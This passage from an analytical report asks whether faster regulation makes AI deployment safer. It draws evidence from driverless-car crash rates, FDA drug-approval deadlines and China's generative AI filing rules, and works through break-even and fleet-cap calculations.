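# Does faster regulation make AI deployment safer, or only earlier? Evidence from driverless cars, drug approval and China's generative AI filings

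## What does it mean for regulation to be fast, and how is safety measured?

Regulation of AI deployment means the government rules and decisions that determine whether an AI system may reach the public, on what terms, and what happens if it does harm. Governments have long controlled medicines and vehicles in similar ways. In all three fields, some people argue that regulators should let products through sooner, because the public would benefit earlier and regulators would learn things from real use that tests could not show. An essay in the online magazine Think Global Health argues that the US should approve drugs earlier and monitor them more closely once they are on sale. Around January 2021, James Owens, then deputy head of the US vehicle-safety regulator, argued in *NHTSA and the Future of Automotive Technology* that his agency should wait to write standards until the technology had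 matured. Both want new products to reach people early, but the essay wants the regulator to act sooner and Owens wants it to wait, so "fast regulation" must mean more than one thing.

### Three kinds of speed

Time to rule is how long a government takes to bring binding rules into force after a technology appears. Time to permission is the time between an application for one product and permission to operate or sell it. Time to correction is the time between the first sign of a hazard and a restriction, recall or withdrawal.

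American federal regulators allow driverless cars onto the market quickly but have been slow to write rules for them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Owens's agency, issues no permits before sale. A manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet the federal standards, so a car of conventional design faces almost no federal wait. Those standards mostly assume a human driver, as the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) points out. Waymo, the largest American driverless-taxi company, opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In July 2026 the federal government was still developing requirements for how such cars behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

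Owens had a serious reason for going slowly, since a rule made early can be wrong. NHTSA mandated air bags before it understood them well, and early air bags killed or badly injured many people, particularly women, who sat too close to the steering wheel. But that reason was stronger in 2021 than it is now that driverless cars carry paying passengers in several cities.

For a drug, time to correction runs from the first published report of a harmful reaction to the first withdrawal. The time between launch and that report measures how long the hazard went unnoticed. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) timed the two stages separately. For drugs launched after 1960, the median time was four years from launch to the report and three years from the report to the first withdrawal. Drugs whose harms were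 reported sooner after launch were not withdrawn any sooner after the report, so faster detection does not seem to lead to faster action.

Even the "first sign" can be unclear, since the maker may be among the last to know. Ford learned of one fatal crash two weeks late, from a social media post, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

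### Who may permit, who may stop, and where

Centralisation depends on how many authorities can permit a product, how many can stop it, and how much territory each decision covers. A system can be centralised on one of these measures but not on another. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can both permit and stop medicines nationwide. For driverless cars, NHTSA has jurisdiction over the vehicle, and the states over how it operates on their roads.

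California divides the job further. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permits testing and deployment, while the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) authorises companies to carry passengers and charge fares. A company needs the matching DMV permit before it can take part in the CPUC's programmes (CPUC, *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*). The DMV rewrote its rules in April 2026 but left the CPUC's requirements unchanged, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Some officials who cannot issue permits can still stop the cars from operating. Under the new DMV rules, a local emergency official can close an area to driverless cars for the length of an incident, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight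 and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

Territory matters most when something goes wrong, because a stop order protects only the people under the authority that issues it. A drug judged too dangerous in one place can stay on sale in another. Of the 462 withdrawn medicines that Onakpoya and colleagues traced, only 43 left the market worldwide, and 179 left it in a single country.

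In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, produced a draft bill to override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Overriding state laws would reduce the number of authorities regulating AI, but it would not by itself create a national authority with the power to halt a product.

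### Checks before sale, checks after sale, and the courts

Pre-market review means checking a product before it may be released to the public. Post-market surveillance means collecting evidence of harm after release and acting on it. Liability works through the courts. A firm that expects to pay for the injuries it causes has a reason to prevent them, even if no official inspects its product.

The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, named four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether the firm or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might do, whether victims would actually sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability works better when firms understand the risk better than officials do, and less well when a firm could go bankrupt before paying or victims cannot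 tell who hurt them. After a car crash, the car's owner can usually be identified, but a patient whose liver fails may never learn whether the drug or the disease was responsible, which is one reason to check drugs in advance. In a second paper that year, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell argued that using both generally works better than using either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and some cases never reach court.

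Regulatory action after a drug reaches the market varies in severity. The FDA can add a boxed warning, its most serious label warning, which leaves the drug on sale. Withdrawal is the judgement that no warning could make the risk acceptable for the approved use. A company may also stop selling a drug that is still approved, so counting every drug that leaves the market as a safety failure would overstate the number of failures. *US postmarketed drug removals* separates these discontinuations from withdrawals.

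### Hazard rate, total harm and counterfactual risk

Exposure is how much the public meets a product: miles driven, patients treated, conversations held. The hazard rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, and total harm is the hazard rate multiplied by exposure. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a driverless fleet improves between its first and second year while growing fivefold (the numbers are invented):

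| | Miles driven | Crashes per million miles | Total crashes | Crashes if humans drove those miles, at 6 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 million | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Year 2 | 5 million | 4 | 20 | 30 |

The hazard rate fell by 60% while the number of crashes doubled. To tell whether the public was better off, we also need the counterfactual risk in the last column, which is the hazard rate of what people would otherwise have used. The fleet had four more crashes than human drivers would have had in the first year, and ten fewer in the second.

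Even that assumes every driverless mile replaced a human one. If half of the second year's trips were new, taken only because the service existed, human drivers would have covered 2.5 million miles and had 15 crashes. The fleet's 20 would then be five more than the public would otherwise have suffered, from cars that are safer per mile than people. (How long a regulator should wait for the rate to fall is a separate calculation.)

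Measuring safety requires a count of exposure, such as miles driven, and regulators have often failed to collect one. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has required companies to report crashes since 2021, but not miles. When the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body, compared driverless cars with human drivers, it found 50 crashes by Cruise vehicles and 10 by Zoox vehicles that a person would typically have reported to the police. It could not turn either count into a rate without knowing the miles driven. Only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage, so IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a rate for Waymo alone, 68% below that of human drivers.

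Researchers can compare types of crashes even without knowing how many miles were driven. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for automated and human driving, across every company that reports. The comparison can show that one type makes up an unusual share of crashes, but not whether a company crashes often. California's new rules require companies to report mileage, which should help researchers calculate crash rates.

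Measuring a fleet's safety also takes many miles of driving. The same rules require 50,000 test miles at each stage before a company may apply to deploy ordinary-sized cars commercially. The IIHS figures imply that human drivers have roughly four police-reportable crashes per million miles, or 0.2 per 50,000 miles. A fleet that crashed five times as often would average one crash over that distance, and would have a better than one-in-three chance of having none. The mileage test can therefore do little to distinguish safe fleets from unsafe ones, so the review has to rely on the written safety case that California also requires.

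Deaths are even harder to compare. Waymo lists about 221 million driverless miles up to March 2026. At the 2019 national average of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had two or three deaths over that distance, too few for a confident comparison. Minor crashes are plentiful, but *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations for such studies, advises caution in extrapolating from them because their causes are not necessarily those of severe crashes.

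### Why a recall or a warning is hard to read

Since hazard rates are scarce, people often judge a regulator by what it does afterwards: warnings issued, products recalled, permits suspended. These are easy to count and hard to interpret. The share of products that a regulator withdraws is roughly

share withdrawn = *h* × *d* × *a*

where *h* is the share of products that are dangerous, *d* is the share of those whose danger somebody detects, and *a* is the share of detected dangers on which the regulator acts. A withdrawal rate of 4% could come from a country where 5% of drugs are dangerous, doctors detect four in five of them, and the regulator removes every one. It could equally come from a country where 20% are dangerous, doctors detect two in five, and the regulator removes half. The second country has four times as many dangerous drugs and an identical record.

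*How safe are new drugs?* (Lexchin, 2014) followed 528 drugs approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009 and found that about 4% of those approved in each five-year period eventually left the market for safety reasons. The steady rate could mean that neither the review nor the monitoring after approval changed, but reports of adverse reactions rose by 799% between 1998 and 2011 while prescriptions only roughly doubled, which suggests that monitoring improved. Lexchin takes this to mean that pre-market review may have become laxer. Under the formula, though, if *d* rose and the total stayed flat, either fewer dangerous drugs were approved or the regulator became less willing to remove them, and Lexchin's reading requires the regulator to have become less willing. He says that only internal government documents could settle the question. The later drugs had also been on the market for less time,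 some for little more than three years, so their safety problems had less time to emerge.

Reporting bias is a difference in what gets recorded that doesn't come from a difference in what happened. It can make a new product look safer or more dangerous than it is. Around half of all crashes by human drivers go unreported, according to IIHS, whereas until 2025 driverless-car companies had to log even a scraped undercarriage. A raw comparison therefore makes driverless cars look worse than they are. Reporting bias also puts carmakers with the best sensors at a disadvantage, since a company that learns of every crash by radio link may report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. For medicines, the FDA says publicity and time on the market are among the factors that affect whether anyone files a report, and it warns against calculating rates from its database.

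Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that regulators gather compliance data to spot problems, but readers then use the data to rank products. They add that the company under study often holds the best exposure data. This is true of Waymo, so independent replication is valuable.

A selection effect is a difference in outcomes caused by which products or firms entered a regime, rather than by the regime itself. Driverless-car companies choose where to operate, and a state that admits them early may also have wide, dry roads. Regulators tend to approve drugs faster when they treat serious illnesses, and patients with those illnesses do badly on any treatment. In both cases, if we simply compared fast with slow regulation, we would attribute to speed a difference that has another cause.

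### The three regimes

Driverless cars come first because their harms are the easiest to measure. Crashes are visible, companies can count miles, and human drivers on the same streets provide a comparison. States also differ in how readily they allow the cars. In California, the DMV and the Public Utilities Commission permit a company to test cars with a safety driver, then without one, and finally to carry paying passengers. This is staged permission, which widens in steps, each tied to evidence from the last.

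Drug approval offers the longest record of the three cases. The FDA has reviewed drugs under deadlines for decades. It permits a company to sell a drug for a stated use, usually after controlled trials in patients. Sometimes it accepts a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as tumour shrinkage that stands in for the outcome patients care about. A regulator can speed up review by hiring more reviewers or by asking for less evidence, and these are different policies. Think Global Health observes that fees from drug companies paid for more FDA staff and cut review times.

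China's filing system is the most relevant of the three cases. Under it, the authorities assess and list a public generative AI model before launch, while a service that calls a filed model needs only registration. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, runs the system under rules that took effect in August 2023. That was less than nine months after the release of ChatGPT, and few governments have acted faster. *What China and Europe reveal about the future of AI regulation*, from the Global Institute for Tomorrow, credits China with refining its rules as deployment proceeds and says that this gives better protection against threats. The article has no figures comparing harm in China and Europe, so that claim is a hypothesis for now.

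### Where the comparison strains

After the FDA approves a drug, its molecule stays the same, so evidence about it accumulates. Driverless software changes after approval, so the miles a fleet logged last year are partly evidence about a program no longer on the road. The ability to change software can also shorten time to correction, since a company can send a repair to every car at once, while recalled pills stay in patients' homes until someone throws them out.

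Chatbots are even harder to compare. A conversation is a poor unit of exposure because one may last ten seconds and another months, and it is unclear whether the user would otherwise have searched the web, asked a friend or used a different chatbot. Some of the harm, such as fraud, falls on people who never used the product. Regulators who can suspend a taxi fleet also have no comparable power over an open model that people already run on their own machines.

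## When does allowing a technology earlier reduce total harm?

A regulator deciding whether to allow a product can make two mistakes. It can admit a product that does more harm than what people already use, or hold back one that would do less. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) illustrates these risks with two US decisions. The United States avoided a disaster by keeping thalidomide off the market before anyone had proved it was harmful. It also banned cyclamate sweeteners, although experience in other countries later produced little evidence that they hurt anyone.

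Officials have more reason to fear approving a bad product than delaying a good one, even when delay does more harm. People harmed by a product can be identified, and some of them sue, but nobody can tell which people in the ordinary accident figures a quicker decision would have saved.

In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, a 2025 post on his blog Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier noted that both sides of the argument about driverless cars appeal to medicine. A neurosurgeon wrote in the New York Times that doctors stop a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. A co-author of a book on automated driving replied that regulators would have halted any drug trial that caused so many deaths. People die in most cancer trials, and the monitors compare deaths among treated patients with deaths in the control group, so the analogy supports judging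 the cars against human drivers. The analogy fails on consent, because pedestrians, unlike trial patients, haven't agreed to take part.

### RAND's case for early release

The strongest case for releasing driverless cars early comes from a study by RAND, an American research organisation. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) compares allowing the cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. It tests each policy in 500 scenarios, which differ in how quickly people buy the cars, how quickly the cars improve, how much extra travel they cause and how much ordinary cars improve.

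RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a scenario in which driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers. They become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of American driving after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. If sales start in 2040 instead, when the cars are nearly perfect, buyers adopt them faster but the total is 580,000. Early release saved more lives in the short term in most of the report's scenarios, and waiting did not lead to fewer deaths in the long term in any of them.

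These are conditional forecasts from 2017. The documentation, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, states that the user supplies the assumptions about adoption and improvement, which the model does not predict. The result also follows largely from the starting point. If the cars are 10% safer on the first day and never get worse, every mile that moves from a human to a computer saves lives. Early release could then do worse than waiting only if the cars increased total driving by more than about 11%. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse co-founded Nuro, a robotics company, and states that he had no influence on the work.

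The assumption that the cars would start out safer was probably right for Waymo, given its crash rate in the IIHS comparison, but outsiders can't tell whether it was right for Waymo's rivals.

The assumption that cars improve with use has weaker support. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Waymo had 34 crashes that set off an airbag in its first 96 million driverless miles, 79% fewer than the 159 it estimated human drivers would have had. By June 2026, Waymo had driven about 271 million miles and put the reduction at 82%, or 357 fewer crashes. These totals imply a reduction of roughly 84% over the most recent 175 million miles. The fleet may have improved a little, but with only 34 crashes in the first period and about 44 in the second, the difference could easily be chance. The mix of cities may also have changed.

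Kalra and Groves of RAND accepted that waiting might lead to few additional deaths if the cars could improve rapidly without widespread deployment, but they thought such improvement implausible. Yet Waymo reached its 79% after driving about 0.003% of the distance that Americans drive in a year. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance, so the figure may not apply to the whole road network. Still, a small fleet seems able to do much of the learning. This weakens the argument that the public must buy the cars in large numbers for them to become safe, but not the argument that safer cars save lives while they are still improving.

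Kalra did not recommend releasing driverless cars as soon as they were 10% safer than the average human driver. She told RAND that a backlash after one bad crash could halt the whole industry, and that the right threshold is probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

Another objection to early adoption is that it can be unfair. Strigini, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list discussion, observes that it raises the ethics of transferring risk between current and future users. Risk can also shift between groups living at the same time. The safety engineer Phil Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines robotaxis that never kill their affluent passengers but triple the risk to poorer pedestrians. In this example total deaths fall, but the pedestrians have good reason to object, and their objection can't be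 resolved by calculating total harm, as the report does next.

### A break-even rule

Kalra and Groves assume that the car is known to be safer, but a regulator usually has to decide about a product that might turn out worse.

Suppose the product has probability *p* of being more harmful than the status quo. The status quo causes *s* harmful events a month. A bad product would cause *b*, which is more than *s*, and a good one would cause *g*, which is less. The regulator can allow the product now, or test it for *T* more months and then allow it only if it is good. If the regulator allows a bad product now, withdrawing it takes *D* months.

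If the product is good, early release prevents *s* − *g* events a month for *T* months, after which the two policies come to the same thing. If the product is bad, early release causes *b* − *s* extra events a month for *D* months. Weighting each outcome by its probability, early release reduces total harm when

(1 − *p*)(*s* − *g*)*T* > *p*(*b* − *s*)*D*

With the invented values *s* = 100, *g* = 80, *b* = 150 and *p* = 0.4, the left side is 0.6 × 20 × *T* = 12*T* and the right side is 0.4 × 50 × *D* = 20*D*, so allowing the product earlier reduces expected harm only if *D* is less than 0.6*T*. If testing would take a year, the regulator has just over seven months to discover that the product is bad and get it off the market.

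This product is worse on average than what it replaces, with 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 150 = 108 events a month against 100. Releasing it early can still reduce total harm, because the regulator keeps the product if it is good and withdraws it if it is bad, but this works only if withdrawal is quick. In RAND's scenarios, *p* is effectively zero, so the right side is too, and the speed of withdrawal doesn't matter.

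*D* includes both the time it takes to notice the hazard and the time it then takes to correct it. Based on the medians that Onakpoya and colleagues found for withdrawn drugs, *D* would be about seven years. With the other numbers unchanged, early release would then reduce total harm only if it avoided nearly 12 years of testing. But the chance that a drug is dangerous after passing its trials is much lower than 40%. At 4%, roughly the share of drugs that Lexchin found Canada eventually withdrew, early release would reduce total harm if it avoided about nine months of testing or more.

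The rule assumes that waiting allows testing to identify every bad product, but testing often misses some because their hazards appear only in ordinary use. If testing would miss half of all bad products, those would harm the public even after a wait, so early release adds only half as much harm and the limit on *D* doubles to 1.2*T*. If testing would find none of them, waiting delays the benefits without preventing any harm.

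The calculation also assumes that regulators never stop a good product by mistake, which could happen in the backlash Kalra worries about. Suppose early release carries a 10% chance that an unlucky accident forces a good product off the market for five years. With *T* at 12 months, the expected gain from early release is 144 events, and the expected loss from a mistaken ban is 0.6 × 0.1 × 20 × 60 = 72. This risk halves the expected gain and cuts the time allowed for withdrawing a bad product from 7.2 months to 3.6.

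### How much use reveals a rare hazard

How long a hazard goes unnoticed depends on how rare it is. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if *n* patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the true risk could still be as high as 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, explains how companies use the rule to set an upper limit on the risk of harms that a trial did not detect. The 3 arises because, if the risk is *r*, the chance that none of *n* patients has the reaction is about *e*^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is almost exactly 3.

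A trial of 3,000 patients with no cases of liver failure can't rule out a risk of one in 1,000. If a million people then took the drug, up to 1,000 could suffer liver failure.

A year before *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same reasoning to cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Showing that a fleet was actually better would take far longer:

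| Outcome | Miles with no events, to show the rate is no worse than for human drivers | Miles to show the rate is 20% better |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The figures in the right-hand column allow for events during the driving and give an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Waymo's 271 million miles nearly match the 275 million, but that figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. One death, regardless of fault, would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

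The miles required increase steeply as the improvement gets smaller. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing that a fleet has 10% fewer deaths than human drivers would take about 51 billion miles, or more than 2,000 years for their hundred cars. *The Enemy of Good* sets its threshold for early release at 10% safer, so no regulator could have confirmed from test driving that a car had met it. In RAND's article, Kalra asked how anyone would know that the cars had reached a given level of safety before people used them widely.

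Even these distances apply only if neither the system nor the way people use it changes, as Strigini notes while defending the statistics against a critic. Driverless software changes, and Koopman points out that moving into a new area can also weaken the earlier evidence.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that regulators should also rely on other evidence, such as simulation and pilot studies, and should plan from the start to revise their rules as results come in. That is sensible, but it means a regulator will usually have to choose *p* by judgement.

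### What a fleet cap can and cannot do

A common compromise is to release the product early but limit how many people are exposed to it. How much this helps depends on when the harm occurs.

A hypothetical software fault causes one serious crash every 10 million miles. If each car drives 50,000 miles a year, a fleet of 100 covers 5 million miles a year and will take two years, on average, to have its first such crash. A fleet of 10,000 will take about a week. Whether investigators need one crash or three to recognise the fault, both fleets will have that many before it is found, so a cap on fleet size delays these crashes without preventing them.

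After the first sign, the cap matters a great deal. Suppose the company and the regulator take six months to respond. The small fleet drives 2.5 million more miles in that time, and we should expect a quarter of a crash. The large fleet drives 250 million and has 25. In general,

expected crashes ≈ *k* + *r* × *m* × *C*

where *k* is the number of crashes needed to recognise the fault, *r* is its rate per mile, *m* is the miles that the fleet drives each month and *C* is the time to correction in months. Only the second term depends on fleet size. Quick correction can do the same job as a cap: the large fleet would do as little damage after the first sign as the small one if someone grounded it within two days.

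A permanent cap on fleet size limits benefits as well as risks, since a good product prevents less harm in a small fleet. Staged permission avoids some of this loss, because the more common faults appear while the fleet is still small and the cap can then be raised. Rare faults may remain, so a regulator that lifts a cap needs to be able to act faster than before.

The argument changes for harms that take time to develop. If a drug causes cancer after ten years, the timing of the first case depends more on how long the drug has been in use than on how many patients take it, and everyone who takes it in those ten years is at risk before any warning. A cap on the number of patients therefore limits the harm caused before the first sign as well as after it.

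### Models of approval, withdrawal and irreversible harm

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) studies the same trade-off with more realistic assumptions about how people learn. It divides a product's life into two stages. Before launch, someone pays for tests and decides whether to introduce the product or give up on it. After launch, evidence keeps arriving, perhaps at a different pace, and enough bad news leads to withdrawal. The paper compares three kinds of regulation: making firms liable for harm, ordering withdrawal, and requiring authorisation before launch.

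The conclusions of *Regulation with Experimentation* depend on how much the product benefits people other than the firm and its customers. If those benefits are large, the law should shield firms from liability, because fear of lawsuits would deter useful products. If they are small, liability helps by discouraging excessive experimentation. A regulator that requires authorisation should be lenient. One reason is that it can reverse a mistaken approval, whereas a firm that gives up on a product never produces the evidence that would have vindicated it.

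That reasoning depends on the regulator being able to withdraw an approval. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, consider activities that are costly to undo, such as mergers. The regulator gets evidence about a merger's effects only after it has happened, when separating the companies is expensive. They find that in some circumstances the regulator should commit in advance never to reopen its decision. Leniency is then harder to defend, because the regulator can't correct a mistaken approval later.

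Some harm can't be undone. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology like generative AI that raises productivity but might be badly misused. Society learns about the danger over time, and sectors that have adopted the technology may be unable to switch back after a disaster. In the model, the best path is gradual and typically convex, so adoption starts slowly and accelerates as society becomes more confident that the technology is safe. The paper also finds that if the potential damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress calls for slower adoption, because a more powerful technology increases the possible irreversible damage as well as the benefits.

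The break-even rule can take irreversible harm into account. Let *K* be the harm that a bad product does on release and that withdrawal cannot reverse. The condition becomes

(1 − *p*)(*s* − *g*)*T* > *p*[(*b* − *s*)*D* + *K*]

In the worked example with a year of testing, the left side is 144. If *K* is 360 events or more, the right side is at least 144 even when *D* is zero, so early release cannot reduce total harm, however quickly the technology is withdrawn. Since 360 events is less than four months of harm under the status quo, irreversible harm can rule out early release without being catastrophic.

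The strength of the case for waiting depends on how people learn about a technology's dangers. Slow adoption improves safety if researchers can study misuse in laboratories, or if time passing without a disaster is evidence about the risk. But if the dangers emerge only when many people use the technology, slow adoption also slows the learning. The underlying disagreement between advocates of early and late release is often about which of these cases applies, and the answer may well differ between hazards of the same product.

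These calculations all treat the chance that a product is bad as fixed, but regulation can change it. In Figueroa and colleagues' model, a firm divides limited resources between making its product work and finding out whether it is harmful. The regulator can investigate only after launch, and can then fine the firm or ban the product. In some versions of the model, it can ban the product without proof of harm.

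They find that the rules that lead the regulator to act efficiently after launch give the firm no reason to look for harm before it. When the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows a product whose risks are unknown, so a firm that uncovers a risk gains nothing and is fined. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans such products. A firm could escape the ban by producing evidence, but the fine would then take all its profit. To get firms to investigate, the law has to accept some inefficient decisions later, for example by capping fines or allowing bans without proof even when the expected harm is small.

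The result is limited because Figueroa and colleagues concentrate on products that are hard to modify, which fits a drug better than a car that receives new software. For simplicity, they also assume that no harm occurs while the regulator investigates, which removes most of *D*. But the incentive they describe is still a problem for any policy of releasing early and correcting later, because firms that expect the regulator to find faults may test less themselves. If that raised *p* from 0.4 to 0.5 in the worked example, the time allowed for withdrawal would fall from 0.6*T* to 0.4*T*. When testing would take a year, that is a fall from about seven months to under five.

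## Are drugs approved under deadline pressure more dangerous?

The break-even rule counts the months of testing that early release avoids. But drug companies have usually finished their main trials before they apply for approval, so a faster review mostly shortens the time FDA staff spend examining the results, in applications that can run to 100,000 pages. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) describes two ways a rushed review could hurt patients. Reviewers might approve a drug they should have refused, or approve a useful drug at an unsafe dose or without a warning about a dangerous combination.

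### The user fee bargain

In the two decades before 1992, the FDA faced no time limit on reviewing new drugs, and critics complained more about slow approvals than about rejections. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act, a bargain between the agency, Congress and the industry, became law in October 1992. Companies would pay fees, and the FDA would use the money to hire staff and aim to decide most applications by a set date. The goal for a standard drug was 12 months, cut to 10 after 1997. The goal was six months for a "priority" drug, one that offers a significant improvement or treats a condition with no satisfactory alternative. Average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (2008).

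The FDA promised to decide 90% of applications on time, and both approvals and rejections count towards that goal. No law obliges it to meet the date for any single drug, but Congress has to renew the fees periodically and has tied renewal to the agency's record. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, point out that tens of millions of dollars for salaries depended on renewal. They also note that a late drug can no longer count towards the year's target, so staff have much less reason to hurry once the date has passed. The pressure is therefore greatest in the last weeks before the deadline.

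### Why errors would gather just before the date

Carpenter and Grimmer (2009), in *The Downside of Deadlines*, model a regulator who learns about a drug from two kinds of evidence: a continuous but noisy measure of how well it works, and adverse events, which arrive at random. The regulator starts with a belief about the drug's quality that has variance *s*, and updates it as evidence comes in. If σ² measures the noise, the variance that remains after *t* months is

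*V*(*t*) = 1 / (1/*s* + *t*/σ²)

With the invented values *s* = 1 and σ² = 6, the variance is 0.5 after six months, 0.375 after ten and 0.33 after twelve. The regulator learns less from each extra month, and approves the drug as soon as the evidence is good enough that learning more is not worth the delay.

In the model, a deadline is a bonus for deciding on time or a penalty for being late. A simplified version shows why it matters most at the end. Let *q* be the value to the regulator of approving a drug now, *w* the value of waiting for more evidence, and *B* the bonus. Without a deadline, the regulator approves when *q* is at least *w*. Months before a deadline, the bonus changes little, because the regulator can wait and still collect it. On the last day, waiting means losing the bonus, so the regulator approves when *q* + *B* is at least *w*. If *w* is 10 and *B* is 3, the regulator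 approves pending drugs worth between 7 and 10 that day, although it would have preferred to keep studying them. The next day the bonus is gone and the threshold returns to 10.

In the full model, the regulator wrongly approves more drugs as the bonus grows, and the increase is often exponential. Carpenter and Grimmer also find that a deadline can make review times less predictable while shortening the average. Congress would then struggle to know how much safety it gave up by raising the penalty for lateness.

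The model's regulator either approves or waits, whereas the FDA can also meet its deadline by rejecting the drug. Cohen and colleagues suggest why regulators under time pressure might lean towards approval, even if rejection seems safer. Approvals are a visible measure of output, which the FDA has cited when asking Congress for money. Companies and patients object to a rejection at once, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. The usual claim is the opposite, that officials fear bad approvals more than delays. Both could be true if caution dominates early in a review and the wish to finish dominates at the end.

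### The Harvard study and the FDA's reply

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examined 313 new drugs approved between 1993 and 2004, 97 of them within two months of the FDA's deadline. Of those 97, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or received a new boxed warning, compared with 3% of the other 216. The odds of a safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for the near-deadline drugs (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8), and the odds of a new boxed warning were 4.4 times as high (1.2 to 20.5). The intervals are wide because few drugs had these problems. KFF Health News reported a total of 21, of which 14 were near-deadline approvals.

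The FDA objected immediately. It could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* (2008), and FDA official Douglas Throckmorton said that the vast majority of new drugs won approval at or just before the deadline anyway. The data the FDA later published don't support his claim, at least for first-round decisions. In those data, 88 of 314 drugs (28%) won approval in the first round of review and in the last two months before the deadline.

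Carpenter admitted that the study had left out four or five boxed warnings, but said that the FDA had missed many as well. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* (2008) gives the corrected figures. The last row of this table combines the FDA's separate lists of withdrawals and new warnings, counting each drug once:

| Count | Near-deadline drugs with a severe safety problem | Other drugs with one |
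|---|---|---|
| Original study | 14% of 97 | 3% of 216 |
| Carpenter's correction | 15% of 88 | 5% of 226 |
| FDA's lists, combined | 13 of 88 (15%) | 23 of 226 (10%) |

Carpenter and the FDA agree on the share of near-deadline drugs that later had safety problems, but disagree about the comparison group. Carpenter's 5% rate implies that about 11 drugs in that group had problems, while the FDA lists 23. Even by the FDA's count, near-deadline drugs were more often withdrawn (5.7% against 2.7%) and more often given new boxed warnings (11.4% against 8.4%), though neither difference was statistically significant.

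Seven of the FDA's 23 drugs are antidepressants or antipsychotics, which received their boxed warnings when the agency acted on whole classes of these medicines. A class-wide warning is weak evidence of how well reviewers handled any one drug. The near-deadline list has similar problems. It includes the antibiotic Trovan twice, under two forms of the active ingredient, and the related diabetes drugs Avandia and Actos, which received their warnings on the same day. With so few cases, reasonable choices about what to count can double the apparent effect or nearly remove it.

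The comparison group is also odd. Of its 23 troubled drugs, 19 had gone through two or three rounds of review, so the FDA had declined to approve them at least once. The painkiller Duract took almost 28 months and three rounds, and was off the market within a year of approval. A long review is often a sign that something is wrong with the application. In a more recent analysis reported by AJMC, a health-care journal, drugs that spent more than 400 days in review reached their first safety action sooner than the others. Comparing drugs approved near the deadline with a group that contains so many doubtful ones could hide some of the harm deadlines cause.

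### The follow-up and the rebuttal

Carpenter and colleagues (2012) first examined whether deadlines change when the FDA approves drugs. Using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, they estimated how likely a drug still under review was to be approved in each month. For priority drugs under the six-month goal, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month the likelihood had dropped about twelvefold. Before the act there was no such peak. For standard drugs, the peak moved from month 12 to month 10 after the goal changed from 12 months to 10. Differences in the drugs themselves are unlikely to explain that shift, so the evidence that deadlines affect the timing of approvals is strong.

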